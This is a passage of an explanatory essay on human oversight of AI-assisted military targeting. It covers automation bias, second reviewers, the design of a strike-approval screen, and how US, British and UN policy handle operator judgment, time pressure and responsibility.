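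Protecting an operator who refuses does not protect the people near the truck if a commander can pass the rejected target to other operators until one approves it. If five operators each independently have a 70 percent chance of rejecting the target, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one approves it. A rejection should therefore stand until somebody produces new evidence.

An independent second reviewer can catch errors and make dissent easier. Milgram found that participants were more willing to refuse when two peers had refused, although Burger's single dissenter had no such effect. But a second person doesn't always catch errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation didn't flag and to follow its wrong instructions.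 Training about automation bias reduced the errors of following wrong instructions, but not the errors of missing events.

The second reviewer helps more if he sees neither the software's label nor the first operator's answer. Even then, the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of the wrong targets. If their misses are unrelated, 4 percent of the wrong targets get past both, but if half of each reviewer's misses come from pictures too unclear for anyone to see the error, about 11 percent do. In that case, clearer pictures would save more lives than a third reviewer.

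The evidence that accountability reduces errors is mixed, and naming the wrong person can put the blame on whoever had the least power. When analysts approve names from a list, a log that shows only who clicked "approve" omits the commander's choice of threshold. The record should name whoever set the threshold, and that person should have to sign for the expected number of mistakes before the list is generated.

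### A screen for approving one strike

An example shows how these measures fit together. At dusk, on the edge of a town, a drone has found the truck described in the first section. A poorly designed approval screen shows a red box around the truck, the words "Rocket launcher, 94%" and a large green button. The drone attacks after a 30-second countdown shown on the screen. Rejecting the target opens a form.

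A better screen begins with the video alone. The operator has 60 seconds to look, zoom in and ask for another angle. She then records what she thinks is on the truck, or that she can't tell, and separately how many people she sees nearby. The count matters because the software may identify the launcher correctly while a dozen people are queuing for bread beside it.

The label appears only now. The screen shows that 70 of every 100 "rocket launcher" labels were right in tests over towns at dusk, instead of showing 94 percent. It places the frames that led to the label beside the ones she marked, and she has 30 seconds to compare them. Approving and rejecting each take one click, and the log records both in the same way, beside the name of the officer who authorised the software for this area.

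She has written "pipes", so the two answers differ. The video goes to a second reviewer, who sees neither. If he also sees pipes or can't tell, the drone holds fire. If nobody answers, the request lapses and the drone keeps watching.

The second reviewer could also check a random tenth of the cases in which the operator and the software agree, because people in the drone simulation grew more confident whenever the robot agreed with them, even when both were wrong.

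| Part of the work | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First operator | 90 seconds per request, busy 70% of the time | 28 requests an hour |
| Disagreements | One request in five, 60 seconds each | 5.6 minutes of second review an hour |
| Random check of agreements | One in ten, 60 seconds each | 2.2 minutes of second review an hour |
| Second reviewer | Busy 70% of the time | Can serve five operators |

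A second reviewer shared by the five operators would increase staff by about a fifth, if the assumptions hold. Delays would probably be a bigger problem than the added salaries, since the operators may send the reviewer several disputed trucks at once.

If jamming cuts the link before the operator decides, the drone has no approval and must not attack. If the link fails just after she approves, the drone is acting on increasingly outdated information, so the approval should expire. A 20-second limit would still let the drone finish most attacks like those Ukrainian pilots make using automated guidance on the final approach. If a drone has no link at all, a screen doesn't help, and someone has to answer the same questions about an area before launch.

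Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and the parts could interfere with each other. Operators who know there is a second reviewer may look less carefully, and those who have to wait for every label may come to resent the software and reject its good advice.

### The cost in speed

The main military objection to human approval is that it takes time, and an army that takes 90 seconds to approve a strike may lose to one that needs no approval. In its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, the US military expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. It also warns, in a passage quoted by NDTV, that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

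The objection is strongest for defence against missiles. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and a hypersonic missile would leave a ship's crew less. The objection is weaker for the truck. If the truck will reach cover in 4 minutes, the operator can finish a 90-second review in time unless they are busy with other targets. More operators would solve that problem without removing human judgment. Speed also has less value when the target is wrong, as it was in Kabul, where the team had eight hours.

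Doctrine written for the fastest case can spread to all the others, and the reverse is also true. A rule that demands 90 seconds for every target would disarm the ship. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) address this in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* by letting the required control vary with the weapon and its use. They draw on a five-step scale that the roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed:

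1. A person deliberates about the target before every attack.
2. A person chooses from a list of targets that software suggests.
3. Software selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software selects and attacks the target without anyone's involvement.

They require the strictest control by default and allow weaker control only for exceptions that states have listed in an international agreement. At every level of control, people must be able to prevent unlawful attacks when the weapon fails, a court must be able to hold someone responsible, and decisions about people's lives must remain with moral agents. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles is an obvious candidate for an exception, unlike a drone that hunts for trucks along a busy road.

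The default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, which makes sense while so little is known about how these weapons behave in combat. But it also makes the model hard to adopt, because states would have to agree on the exceptions. The scale measures where the person stands in the sequence, as the older labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" do. Removing the countdown from the poor screen could move it from the fourth level to the third, but its operator would still see a misleading 94 percent and have to fill in a form to say no. An agreement based on the scale would therefore need the design conditions as well.

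### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. It doesn't define "appropriate", a term US officials have described as deliberately flexible. The 2023 text is the first major update since the 2012 version. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, comments on the update.

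This update's change from "human operator" to "operator" has no practical effect, though critics sometimes claim it weakened the policy. As Human Rights Watch points out, the 2023 text defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so software can't be one.

Other changes may matter more. The 2012 version required officials to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while the new one calls for "sufficient confidence", a phrase it uses six times by Human Rights Watch's count. The new version also removes several references to "control". A Pentagon official said the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. Human Rights Watch fears that a new definition of "unintended engagement" leaves out unintended harm to bystanders, but the full definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

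The 2023 text omits an earlier requirement that bears directly on jamming. The 2012 version required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft be designed so that, if it lost its communications link, it would not select and attack targets that no authorised person had chosen. A drone that began choosing its own targets when the link failed would now count as an autonomous weapon and would normally need approval from senior officials. The approval requirement is still a safeguard, but officials can approve such a weapon, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review altogether "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to go through the review.

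Some of the directive's requirements match the design conditions. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. Operators must understand what the system can and can't do. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. This rule resembles a ban on attacking by default, but it applies when the weapon exceeds its limits, not when the operator is too busy to answer.

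The rules for the screen are looser. The screen must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the state of the system, and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does. The poor screen in the example could meet all these requirements. Its operator would know exactly what the button does and that the drone will attack in 30 seconds. The drone would need the senior review because it attacks without approval, but a version that waited for her click would not. The US Department of Defense does not limit requests, set a minimum review time or require a second reviewer. The directive gives operators no special protection if they reject a target, although general military law lets them refuse clearly unlawful orders.

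It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover planning software such as Maven, even when a commander uses the software's list to choose a thousand targets.

The text may soon change again. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been published by the end of the UN conference in November. The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. A supervisor with a veto could satisfy that definition, but on a generous reading, someone who inspects the damage after an attack and adjusts the software before the next one could too. The White House also ordered a training curriculum on the capabilities and limits of AI, which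 could include practice with failures, and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

### British policy and the UN talks

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British defence ministry's policy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The ministry rejects a general duty of real-time supervision because a ship may have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than anyone can react. This is the strongest form of the objection that human supervision is too slow. It supports an exception for ships, but the policy applies the same flexible standard to every weapon.

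Its principles for military AI are clearer about responsibility than about workload. Someone must be responsible for each system, the people concerned must understand its output, and the system must be demonstrably reliable. A unit could meet all three requirements and still give one operator 60 requests an hour.

At the United Nations, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. Their group of experts agreed in 2019 that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Its 2023 report adds that states must train operators and, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The group's later draft text also asks states to reduce automation bias. Either a single lecture on the bias or every condition on the better screen could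 count as doing so.

| Condition | US directive (2023) | British policy (2022) | UN expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator judges before seeing the advice | No | No | No |
| Reliability shown for present conditions | Realistic testing, but no duty to show the results on the screen | System must be demonstrably reliable | No |
| Evidence that can be checked | Technology and data must be transparent and explainable to relevant staff | Output must be understood | No |
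| Practice with failures | Training must cover limitations | Not specified | Training, not specified further |
| Cap on requests or minimum review time | No | No | No, though it limits the scale of operations |
| No attack when time runs out | Only if the weapon exceeds its limits | No | No |
| Protected refusal or second reviewer | No | No | No |
| Responsible person | Staff remain responsible | Responsibility must be clearly established | People remain responsible |

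The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to early on 21 November 2026 but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN secretary-general had wanted one finished by the end of that year. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty mandate* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group instead has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and noted that a treaty remains possible.

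Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In October, in a UN General Assembly committee where no state has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. At least 35 of them are not parties to the convention, so that vote overstates support within it.

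The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. A restriction on using such weapons in towns would have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia, but a ban on targeting people would not have if, as investigators think, the drone's software was aiming at propane tanks.

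Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover drones that attack only after an operator approves on a screen, or strikes on people whose names analysts approve from a list. The expert group could decide that a weapon counts as autonomous when the person approving its targets has too little time or information to judge them. It would then have to define how much time and information is enough, and the states that opposed binding rules in November would have to agree to that threshold.
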